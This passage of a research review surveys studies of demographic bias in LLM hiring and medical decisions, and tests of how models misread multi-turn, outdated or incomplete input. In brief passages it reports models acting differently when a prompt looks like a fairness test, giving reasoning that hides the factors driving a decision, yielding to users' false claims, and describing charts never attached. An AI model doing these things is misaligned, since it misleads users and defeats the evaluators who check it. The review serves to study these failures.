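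The trials were highly artificial. A sensible assistant would decline to convict someone based on a tweet, but the models could not decline because the method only compared the probabilities of fixed verdicts. Most of the models were also small and predated modern chatbots. The difference between open and hidden prejudice is better supported, because further checks ruled out a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar.

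Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, studied résumé ranking with text-embedding models. These models turn each document into a list of numbers, and software can then rank résumés by how closely their numbers match those of a job description. The experiment used models from three companies and 120 first names associated with Black and white men and women (University of Washington, 2024). Wilson and Caliskan found that Black men were at a disadvantage in up to 100 per cent of cases, and that résumé length and how often a name occurred in text also affected the rankings.

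These results come from an embedding model, which news about "LLM hiring bias" can easily obscure. An embedding model does not write replies or decide whom to interview, and it is not trained, as a chatbot is, in how to answer questions about people. The results are relevant to search tools that rank candidates, but they are weak evidence about a current chatbot that reads one résumé at a time.

### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

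By early 2024, GPT-4 did well on tests that asked about stereotypes openly. On one set of ambiguous questions, it correctly replied 98 per cent of the time that it lacked enough information. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, later published in *PNAS*) introduced two less direct tests.

The first asks a model to write one of two words, such as "girl" or "boy", next to each word in a list. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to each. Five of the seven "girl" subjects were humanities or arts, and five of the seven "boy" subjects were sciences. The bias score adds the two stereotypical shares and subtracts 1:

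5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43.

A score of 0 means no association and 1 means complete sorting. When the two words were "black" and "white", GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight pleasant words and "black" next to all eight unpleasant ones, which gives a score of 1.

The second test checks for the same association in a model's decisions. The model writes short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggests which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which a workshop on management. GPT-4 was more likely to give Ben the management workshop. In another version, it was more likely to suggest a secretarial job for a Black candidate and an executive job for a white one. Bai and colleagues tested eight models on 21 stereotypes and found significant bias, averaged across the models, on 19 of them in each test. When GPT-4 did both tasks in one prompt, each extra point on the word score multiplied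 the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7.

These tests reveal slight preferences because the model has to give each person a different role. When Bai and colleagues described only one person and asked for a yes or no, GPT-4 showed less bias. The extreme result for "black" and "white" may also be partly due to the use of "black" for bad things unrelated to race. The association was weaker with African names, and there was no significant word association for Asian or Hispanic names.

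Psychologists still disagree about what the human version of the test measures, and Bai and colleagues warn against comparing human scores directly with LLM scores. They also do not want a model to lose the associations entirely, because a model that had never learned a stereotype might be unable to recognise one. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* found that reasoning before answering reduces such bias only in some cases.

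### Emergency patients and generated résumés

Omar and colleagues (2025) applied the paired design to medicine. They gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details but a different description of the patient. The models produced more than 1.7 million outputs. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments when the patient was labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other groups. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

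All nine models showed these patterns, and neither clinical reasoning nor guidelines supported the differences. A gap in this study does not always show which group fared worse, because an extra scan might find a tumour but an unnecessary invasive procedure can injure a patient. The experiment used written cases. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* says the team planned to simulate longer clinical conversations next and pilot models in hospitals.

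Bias can also affect what a model makes up. According to a Nature Asia press release on *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025), the researchers had ChatGPT write roughly 40,000 résumés for 54 occupations using male and female names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger than the men on average. When it then rated the résumés, it scored older men above women. Stanford University (2025) reports that the women's résumés also showed less experience.

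The people in this experiment do not exist, so their résumés can be wrong only on average, and US census data show no systematic age difference between working men and women. The two stages could also compound each other if someone uses an LLM to draft a résumé from a few details and an employer uses another to score it, because the first may leave out experience that the second would score highly.

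### Realistic hiring prompts and an edit inside the model

Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could reduce bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that this worked with simple prompts. They then kept an instruction against bias in every prompt but added details that a real employer might include, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details from Meta's careers pages, the gap for the open model Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

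The effect was hard to predict. Asking the three commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. For that condition, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected almost everyone. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black and female candidates. Removing the praise of diversity found in Meta's pages made little difference, although it had seemed an obvious cause.

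For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's race or gender changed, but its reasoning never mentioned either. Models also favoured candidates in the alumni networks of Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black institutions, over candidates in those of Georgetown or Emory, so removing names would not have been enough to prevent bias.

Karvonen and Marks therefore edited the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token as it processes text. They averaged the activations for texts about white people and for otherwise similar texts about Black people. The difference between the averages, after some rescaling, gives a direction u in the space of activations. For any activation v, the product ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along that direction. If b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit is

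v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u.

Suppose the two groups' averages along this direction are 4 and 2, so b = 3. An activation at 4.3 moves down by 1.3, and one at 1.8 moves up by 1.2, so both end up at 3. Their components at right angles to the direction do not change. The software does this for race and gender, at every token and in every layer.

The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. It also reduced the preference based on colleges, although Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from a separate set of short, artificial scenarios. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Employers can apply the edit only to models whose internal computations they can change, which rules out most commercial chatbots. The experiment compared only two racial groups and two genders, and most prompts lacked a detailed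 job description.

### Why hiring studies disagree about direction

Gao and colleagues tested the effect of model generation most directly. They gave 14 models the same 24,024 pairs of applications for real US job adverts and used a simple prompt to request a "yes" or "no" answer. The table shows six of the models.

| Model (year of release) | Only the white-sounding name selected | Only the Black-sounding name selected | Gap, white minus Black (points) |
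|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | −0.14 |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | −1.60 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model that significantly favoured white-sounding names and the only one that significantly favoured men, by 1.92 points. Ten of the other 12 models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.80 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reviews an earlier study by Rozado, which found a preference for women in nearly all of 22 models across 70 professions.

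This makes model generation a good explanation for much of the disagreement, but the evidence for the older generation comes from a single model. The gap also does not move steadily towards zero among the newer models. GLM-5.1, the most recent of the 14, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black-sounding names. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training caused the reversal, but their study included no base models to test this. Their explanation would fit Wilson and Caliskan's results for embedding models.

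The row for gpt-oss-120b shows that a small gap can coexist with many changed decisions. The two versions of an application received different decisions in 2,803 pairs, or 12 per cent. Since the model selected only 13 per cent of candidates, nearly half of those it selected would have been rejected under the other name. Gao and colleagues treat output at temperature zero as deterministic, but gpt-oss-120b was the least repeatable model in Sarkar's tests, so much of the variation could be noise.

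Realistic prompts do not explain the change in the direction of the bias. In Karvonen and Marks's experiments, more realistic prompts made the gaps larger, but the models always favoured the same groups. Gao and colleagues used much simpler prompts and found a preference for Black-sounding names.

Models may also favour minorities when they rate people separately but penalise them when they rank people side by side. Lukk's *FairFund-Bench* (2026) found this reversal in decisions about charitable aid. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested for it in hiring, lending and medical triage, using five recent models including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. None of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, Black candidates scored 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale, about half the advantage in the charity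 study. The hiring test that used ranking found no penalty and was precise enough to rule out one as large as the charity study's biggest. The ranking tests for lending and triage were not precise enough to rule out a penalty of that size.

The null result is also limited because Vohra and Ravikiran allowed models to rank candidates equally. Whenever four applications had identical content or differed only in a hobby, the models gave them all the same rank. Researchers therefore learn nothing from comparing identical résumés side by side unless they forbid ties, and then list order may decide the outcome. In rankings of varied applications, the first candidate listed gained 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic difference in the study.

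When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded the instructions, Black candidates appeared to score 0.32 points lower. The schedule had mistakenly paired Black names with weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

The direction of the bias can even depend on which question a researcher asks about the same candidate. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that LLMs were more likely to hire women and rated them as better qualified, yet recommended lower pay for them. Comparing two names also cannot reveal whether adding any name changes the score. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) included résumés with no name and found that some models scored named candidates of every race lower than the nameless version, while others scored named candidates higher.

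For recent chatbots that judge applicants one at a time, the evidence points to either no average gap or a small one in favour of Black and female candidates, though individual scores may still vary. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes with other surnames on four current open models. They found no significant overall difference, but gpt-oss-120b gave one résumé 55 out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. In another case, the candidate with the disadvantaged-group surname scored 23 points higher. Roy and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, so the examples show that large differences occur but not that caste caused them.

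### When a group difference reflects a base rate

The base rate of a condition, meaning how common it is in a group, can be relevant to a decision. Suppose a disease affects 2 per cent of group A and 1 per cent of group B, and a symptom is ten times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the symptom has a 17 per cent chance of having the disease in group A and a 9 per cent chance in group B. A model that orders a test only for the patient in group A may be using this information well, but a paired-prompt experiment would record a difference in treatment. If both patients' records already contain a definitive test result, the group label adds no information, and the same difference in treatment would be an error.

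The dispute is therefore partly about whether the label adds information to everything else the model has read. In hiring, a résumé already lists a candidate's experience and qualifications, so a name should add very little. Many people would also object to using the name even if it did predict something, because applicants should be judged on their own record. Gao and colleagues take this view and count a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

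Bias is harder to identify in medicine, since age, sex and ancestry can affect the risk of disease. Some mental health problems are more common among LGBTQIA+ people, which might justify an extra question. Justifying six or seven times as many assessments, as in Omar and colleagues' study, would require showing that a patient's identity adds enough to the clinical details of each case. The argument for treating patients differently by income is weaker still, because being able to pay for a scan does not make it more necessary.

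A base rate also has to be correct, and the census shows no age gap like the one in ChatGPT's résumés. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, 92.8 per cent of the 250 imaginary patients produced by one GPT-4 model were male, compared with 49 per cent of the UK population. The population may not be the right comparison for every disease, but few diseases affect one sex so disproportionately. A model that has learned roughly the right proportions can still exaggerate them in this way if it always chooses the most probable token.

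Predictions about people raise a similar problem. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had six models play job seekers and rate their interest in job adverts out of 10. When an advert contained coded language that suggested exclusion, Black personas gave the lowest scores, about 6.8 for both men and women. These scores could reflect a stereotype or accurately predict that such adverts put Black applicants off. Only a comparison with real applicants could settle which it is. Zhao and colleagues settled the same question for political reactions to inkblots by making a comparison with real people.

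However, a model's decisions are not necessarily fair just because they match human behaviour. *FairFund-Bench* rewards models for following people's tendency to give less to those who caused their own need, but warns that this tendency is not a principle of justice. Bai and colleagues, and Karvonen and Marks, distinguish between a model that has learned a stereotype and one that uses it in a decision. A model needs to know a stereotype to explain a sexist joke, but it does not need one to choose between two accountants.

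### From paired prompts to decisions in real use

A model can treat groups equally and still be bad at choosing candidates. For example, a program that tossed a coin for each candidate would show no average gap between groups. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) therefore tested whether models picked the better-qualified of two candidates. Most did so more than 95 per cent of the time when the difference in qualifications was large, but many fell below 90 per cent when it was small.

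Real applicants also differ in their schools, career breaks, hobbies and writing style, all of which may be associated with a group. A paired prompt holds most of these constant, so it can isolate the effect of a name but cannot measure the combined effect of all the differences associated with a group. It also does not show what happens after the model replies. Roy and colleagues cite experimental evidence that biased recommendations influence the people who review them, so having a recruiter make the final decision may not remove the bias.

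A model may also behave differently when it is obviously being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models prompts the models had received earlier and asked what they were for. The models described 89 per cent of the side-by-side comparisons of identical applications as tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2 per cent of the rankings in which the applications also varied in quality. The models gave these answers afterwards, in separate conversations, so the answers do not show that the models had recognised the test while ranking. However, *FairFund-Bench* found larger disparities with disguised prompts.

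Companies keep their prompts and scoring methods private, so outside researchers can rarely test the products employers use and have to build approximations. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The ruling did not decide whether the claims are true, and an experiment on a general-purpose chatbot cannot show whether they are.

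A hand-written rule is easier to challenge than a bias an LLM has learned. If a program subtracts five points for a career break of more than a year, anyone with access to the code can find the line, ask whether it disadvantages mothers and delete it. They would still need data about applicants to work out how many mothers it affects, and a rule that looks neutral can have very unequal effects. With an LLM, a similar penalty may appear neither in the code nor in the model's written explanation. Karvonen and Marks's edit is the nearest equivalent to deleting the line, but they had to estimate the direction from examples. The Gemma-3 models' lower general knowledge scores suggest that the edit also removed some useful information.

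## Conversation and context tests of how models misread requests

A model can have the knowledge a task requires and still answer wrongly because it misread the request. To test for this, researchers keep the task the same and change how the model receives the information. They spread an instruction over several messages, add an outdated document, have a user insist on something false, or remove an image the question depends on. These tests cover five kinds of misreading, illustrated here with invented examples.

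| Kind of misreading | Example |
|---|---|
| Assuming missing details | A parent asks for the dose of a painkiller without mentioning the child's age, and the model gives the adult dose. |
| Relying on irrelevant or outdated material | A search returns a withdrawn guideline, and the model recommends the treatment in it. |
| Losing track over several turns | A user mentions a nut allergy in the second message, and the recipe in the ninth reply contains almonds. |
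| Confusing a belief with a fact | A user writes "I think my lease ends in May", and the model drafts a letter stating that it does. |
| Answering about material never received | A user forgets to attach an X-ray, and the model describes a fracture. |

### One instruction spread over several messages

People often begin with a vague request and add details later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) imitates this by splitting each of 600 complete instructions from existing tests into short pieces. One instruction is a school mathematics problem about Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first piece contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready. The other four give the occasion, how fast he makes snowballs, how many he wants and how fast they melt.

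GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever best fitted the conversation. The model under test could reply in any way, and its instructions did not mention that more details would follow. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the user had no pieces left.

Laban and colleagues compared these conversations with two kinds of single message. One contained the original instruction. The other listed all the pieces as bullet points, to check whether splitting the instruction had lost information. The table gives the scores out of 100 for GPT-4.1, one of the two most capable models in the study.

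| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Commands to other software | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

Across all 15 models, scores for the bullet points averaged 95 per cent of those for the original instructions, so the rewording did little harm. When the models received the pieces one at a time, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent in relative terms. Strong and weak models lost about the same share of their scores.

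A model that makes a reasonable early guess and later corrects it still gets full marks. After learning the rate and the target, most people would say that Jay needs 60/20 = 3 hours. Once the user mentions the melting, Jay is losing 8 snowballs an hour, for a net gain of 12, so the answer becomes 60/12 = 5 hours. The split version allows several attempts, compared with one for the single message.

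Laban and colleagues identified four likely causes. Models propose a full solution too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then patch that solution instead of starting again. They also give too much weight to the first and last messages, and they write long replies that introduce more assumptions. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost as badly as the others, and their replies were about a third longer. Those replies stay in the context window, where the model can confuse its own assumptions with the user's requirements.

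### Lost ability and lost consistency

Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times at temperature 1, which let them divide the loss into two parts. They define aptitude as the 90th percentile of a model's scores on an instruction, roughly its best-case result, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions reduced aptitude by an average of 16 per cent and increased unreliability by 112 per cent. A model's best and worst runs on the same split instruction differed by about 50 points.

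This suggests that models usually remain able to do the task but no longer do it dependably. However, the measure exaggerates the contrast because four of the six tasks are marked either right or wrong. If a model solves a problem in all ten runs with the original instruction but in only two of ten when the instruction is split, its average falls from 100 to 20 and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Its aptitude stays at 100, because two successes in ten keep the 90th percentile there. The whole loss therefore counts as inconsistency, although many users would say that the model had become much worse at the task.

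Lowering the temperature made single-message answers much more consistent. For GPT-4o, unreliability on the original instructions fell from 17.8 points at temperature 1 to 2.8 at temperature 0. With split instructions, it fell only from 41.0 to 31.8, and it was still about 30 points when the simulated user also ran at temperature 0. The small variation that remains at temperature 0 can accumulate in a conversation, because one different word in the first reply changes the input to every later reply.

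### Newer models and attempted fixes

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39 to 33 per cent. Python tasks improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20 per cent. Overall, progress was slower than on factual questions over a similar period.

Models also do worse in longer conversations. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) measured how often models kept to what had been established earlier in a dialogue. Between turns 20 and 50, the rate fell from 92.5 to 82.5 per cent for GPT-5.4, from 47.5 to 32.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 100 to 95 per cent for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. With 40 scenarios, five points represents two conversations, but the gap between the models is far too large to be chance. The paper suggests that models often recall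 the earlier information but fail to act on it.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether models' own earlier replies mislead them. On 48 tasks, models received the user's messages either with or without those replies. GPT-4o mini solved 43 tasks without the replies and 33 with them. Mistral-7B solved 17 without them and 3 with them, often because it kept producing requests for more information after the last message had supplied it. Llama 4 Scout solved 46 without them and 41 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. None of these models is recent, but the experiment isolates the effect of the replies well because the user's messages were the same in both versions.

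This would also explain why repeating the user's requirements only partly helps. When Laban and colleagues added a final message restating them all, with the old replies still in the context, GPT-4o's average on four tasks rose from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below its 93.0 with the original instructions. They advise users to ask the model to summarise all the requests so far, then to paste the summary into a new conversation.

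Training can improve accuracy further. *Found in Conversation* (2026) trained small models to wait until they had enough information, then answer as they would have answered a complete instruction. Accuracy on split instructions rose from 44.7 to 71.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. The examples of waiting came from GPT-4o mini, but examples Llama generated itself worked almost as well (70.1 per cent). This suggests that the small model already had most of the ability it needed and had learned to answer too soon, though the training used the same general format as the test.

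### Requests that are ambiguous to people too

One objection to such tests is that a person would also misunderstand many of the prompts. For example, nobody can guess that snowballs are melting. If the intended interpretation appears only in the researcher's answer key, a wrong answer is weak evidence about the model.

The objection is strongest against tests that grade a model on whether it should have waited. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) built 504 split conversations and labelled each point in them as answerable or not. Eight people audited the labels and found a systematic defect. Some conversations were labelled unanswerable until the user confirmed what anyone would assume. An example would be treating a request to add up a list of prices as incomplete until the user said that the prices were all in the same currency. After repairs, 423 conversations remained. Gupta, Siegel and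 Ayestaran report in *MultiChallenge Update* that the developers of MultiChallenge, another conversation test, also revised about 54 tasks to make them less ambiguous.

The objection that the requests are ambiguous is weaker against Laban and colleagues' results. Their simulated user has supplied all the information by the last message, which resolves any earlier ambiguity, and models have little difficulty when the same information comes in a single message. Real users would probably cause more difficulty than the simulated ones, because they change their minds and never supply some details.

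Ordinary software usually rejects incomplete requests. A booking form, for instance, will not submit without a date if a programmer decided in advance to make that field compulsory. Software also sometimes fills gaps silently. A spreadsheet skips blank cells when it totals a column, even if somebody forgot to enter a figure, but that rule is fixed and documented, so a user can look it up. An LLM's assumption about a child's age, by contrast, may change from run to run and may never appear in the reply.

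No one could list the required details for every request people make of a chatbot, and a model that asked about every missing detail would be exhausting to use. A sensible compromise is to ask only when the answer would change the result. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's page about that model, describes it as filling routine gaps from context and asking when a missing detail could alter the outcome. This is a developer's account of its own product, but the aim is right. In the painkiller example, the child's age is worth asking about, and the reason for the headache may be too.

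### Long texts and outdated documents

Early research on how models use supplied material focused on where a fact appeared in it. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) found that models of the time used information best when it was near the start or end of a long input. In the worst cases, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered less accurately with the supplied documents than without them. This problem is now mostly solved for simple retrieval. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, a review of OpenAI's late-2025 model, notes much better scores on "needle in a haystack" tests, which hide one fact in a long text. But answering correctly takes more than finding the fact, and models fail the snowball problem even though it is only five short messages long.

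*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) examines a harder problem: material that is easy to find but should not be used. It covers 317 cases in which official advice or rules were reversed, in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. For example, doctors once routinely gave beta-blockers after a heart attack even if the heart still pumped normally, but later guidance withdrew or narrowed that recommendation. The researchers first asked models about each case without any document, then supplied a genuine but outdated source and counted how many previously right answers became wrong.

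Llama lost 30 per cent of its right answers and Qwen 37 per cent when the prompt did not tell them to trust the outdated document. When the prompt told them to follow it, the losses rose to 66 and 75 per cent. Following an outdated document on instruction is arguably a correct reading of the request, so these higher losses are weaker evidence of misreading than they look. The losses without the instruction are harder to excuse, because the models could give the current answer without help but replaced it after being shown one outdated page.

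Newer models knew more, but outdated documents still misled them. GPT-5.5 answered 83 of the medical questions correctly without documents, then changed 74 of those answers when given a single outdated one. The open models were most resistant on software questions, with losses of 17 to 35 per cent. The models followed up-to-date documents in 97 to 100 per cent of trials, so they could use the information they received well but were bad at judging whether it still applied.

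The team then kept the document the same and changed only the question's stated date. In 50 cases, the advice was valid on the first date but superseded by the second. Changing the date alone had little effect on the answers. If the prompt also said when the advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The larger Llama model switched in 47 cases when this information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

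A database can solve this problem with an expiry column and a query that excludes expired rows. The results suggest that LLM products could do something similar, since large models use an explicit expiry date almost perfectly. But a guideline seldom states when it will be replaced, so somebody has to maintain a record of expiry dates. Ranking search results partly by recency reduced the losses by only 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and only where the dates were accurate.

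### What the user believes

A model also has to track who is vouching for a statement. "The lease ends in May" and "I think the lease ends in May" contain the same claim, but the second presents it as the speaker's belief, which may be wrong.

Suzgun and colleagues tested this distinction in *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), using 13,000 questions and 24 models. In one type of question, a speaker states a belief and asks whether they hold it. If someone says, "I believe that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. Do I believe that?", the correct answer is yes, although the belief is false. GPT-4o answered 98.2 per cent of these questions correctly when the belief was true and 64.4 per cent when it was false. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from over 90 per cent to 14.4 per cent.

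The models did much better on questions about a third person's false belief than on questions about the speaker's own. The newer models in the study scored 95 per cent on the former and 62.6 per cent on the latter. They evidently could represent a false belief, so most likely they were trying to correct the user when the falsehood was in the first person. In a chat about the Great Wall, that correction may be more useful than a literal "yes". It would be a serious error in a summary of a witness statement or a therapist's notes, which needs to report what the person believed. Even the newer models date from 2024 and early 2025, and few users would ask such an odd question.

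The opposite error, accepting a user's false belief as fact, has attracted more research. Researchers writing in The Laconia Daily Sun describe a three-stage test. A model writes true and false statements about a film or book, then judges in a separate conversation which are true. Finally, a user mentions one of the false statements in passing, for instance by saying they love a scene that does not exist. Models often accepted claims they had already identified as false. *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a press release from the Rochester Institute of Technology, describes replies that mixed accurate details about Hitler with invented film scenes that mentioned him. The user's remark presupposes that the scene exists, and the most natural way to continue a conversation with a fan is to discuss it.

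Repetition has a similar effect. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* summarises an experiment in which seven models were repeatedly given false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm them and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more easily misled about obscure topics, which fits the pattern in factual tests, since a model that has learned less about a subject has less information that contradicts the user's claim. Some models rejected a statement, accepted it and then rejected it again within the same conversation.

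DeepSeek-R1 scored as the most persuadable model, but mainly because the researchers could not reliably interpret its sarcastic answers. Marvin Slepian, the senior author, complains that the flaws remain unfixed after three years of work, but the newest of the seven models dates from January 2025. Four of the models corrected every error when given a second chance.

### Taking back a false statement

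A user who has misled a model may notice the mistake and withdraw it. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested whether this works. A simulated user pressed a chosen wrong answer to a multiple-choice question with increasing insistence, then took it back. Shnaidman compared the probability of that wrong answer, w, with its probability in a conversation without any pressure:

Δ = P(w after the retraction or other repair) − P(w in a clean conversation).

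If the model gives w a probability of 0.10 in a clean conversation and 0.35 after the repair, Δ is 0.25, so the false claim still affects the model. When the user asked Mistral-7B to ignore the earlier claims, Δ was 0.66 on a difficult set of questions, so the request had very little effect. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, Δ was 0.27 on the same questions and close to zero on an easier set about common misconceptions.

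Seven models and two sets of questions gave 14 combinations. Retracting the claim, adding a system instruction to disregard it, or telling the model to check its answer restored normal behaviour in only two or three of them. Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary worked in 11, and deleting the conversation worked in all 14. Deletion was almost certain to work, since it leaves the model with almost the same prompt as the clean version. Shnaidman also set a strict standard for recovery, which required accuracy within one percentage point of normal, among other conditions.

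All seven models were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, which matters. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, began with questions that a model had answered correctly in two different wordings. They applied pressure until it adopted a false answer, saved the conversation at that point and asked again, both with the conversation in place and with a fresh start. Llama 3.2 3B gave the right answer in 24 of 300 cases with the conversation and in 267 without it. A small DeepSeek model did better with the conversation, giving the right answer in all 62 cases, compared with 54 without it.

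Six newer models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8, showed no general benefit from starting a new conversation. They recovered in 79 of 87 cases with the earlier conversation and 75 of 87 without it. They recovered in only 57 when the question was repeated in different words after five unrelated exchanges, so even recovered answers were somewhat fragile. The prompts in these comparisons differed slightly in wording. In a more tightly controlled version, Llama 3.2 3B still did much better without the misleading history (42 of 46 answers right, compared with 16 with it), while the differences for the other models tested were not statistically reliable.

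Opening a new chat is therefore still an easy and sensible option for someone who has confused a model, but the evidence does not show that models cannot recover from false statements. Supplying a good source can also help. In Shnaidman's experiment, adding trusted evidence while keeping the misleading conversation raised accuracy from 36.8 to 92.9 per cent. That evidence came from the test's own answer key, so a real search would probably help less.

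### Images that were never attached

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with that model, describes a test of how models respond to missing input. OpenAI removed all the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, so a suitable reply would point out that there was no chart. OpenAI's o3 answered as if it had seen one 87 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-5's reasoning version.

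OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to reinforcement learning that rewards confident guesses, much like the test scoring that Kalai and colleagues criticise. For GPT-5, the company removed important content from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting it could not complete them.

The missing-chart test closely resembles that training, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of incomplete request. AbstentionBench, a broader test in the same report, contains questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. GPT-5 recognised 53 per cent of the cases in which it should have abstained, compared with 44 per cent for o3, a much smaller gain than on the missing-chart test.

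Missing images can also go unnoticed because models often guess the right answer. The Decoder reports a later experiment in which models answered questions from medical image tests without the images and reached up to 99 per cent of their normal accuracy. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. It outperformed every leading model tested, as well as radiologists, apparently by learning which answers tend to follow which questions. A hospital that chose a system by its score on such a test would learn little about whether the system could read an X-ray.

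Before the model replies, an application built on an LLM could check whether a message that mentions an attachment has one. This takes a few lines of ordinary code, but it would not catch a blank scan or a photograph of the wrong patient.

### Medical advice to members of the public

All of these tests use prompts or users that researchers control. Bean and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), instead studied real people. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and to decide what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned each person to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source.

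When given the full scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 per cent. Neither result was better than the control group's.

The saved conversations show where the information was lost.

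| Stage | Relevant condition identified |
|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario (average of three) | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o's replies to participants | 65.7% |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% |

The drop was roughly 30 percentage points between the scenario and the model's replies, and about the same between the replies and the participants' answers. This split is approximate because the stages do not cover exactly the same models.

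Much of the first loss came from information that people left out. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the first message contained only part of the relevant information. One participant with a gallstone scenario described severe stomach pain and vomiting after a takeaway meal but did not say where the pain was. A doctor would have asked, but Command R+ suggested indigestion, and the participant accepted that. The model answered as if it had enough information, as in the split-instruction tests, except that here the participant never supplied the missing detail.

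The second loss arose after the model replied, and was not a misreading by the model. The replies often mentioned several possible conditions, and people without medical training had to decide which to believe. Some ignored a correct suggestion. A model that asks better questions could recover much of the first loss, but the three models in the trial were all from 2024 and are a poor guide to how well current ones do that. Even a more accurate model would not necessarily ensure that a worried person picks the right condition from a list.

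Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with LLMs playing patients. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition about 60 per cent of the time, far more often than the real people did. Simulated users are cheap and tests with them can be repeated, which is why Laban and colleagues used them for more than 200,000 conversations. But they give more complete information than people do and make better use of the replies.

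## Summary comparisons and altered problems that reveal over-generalisation

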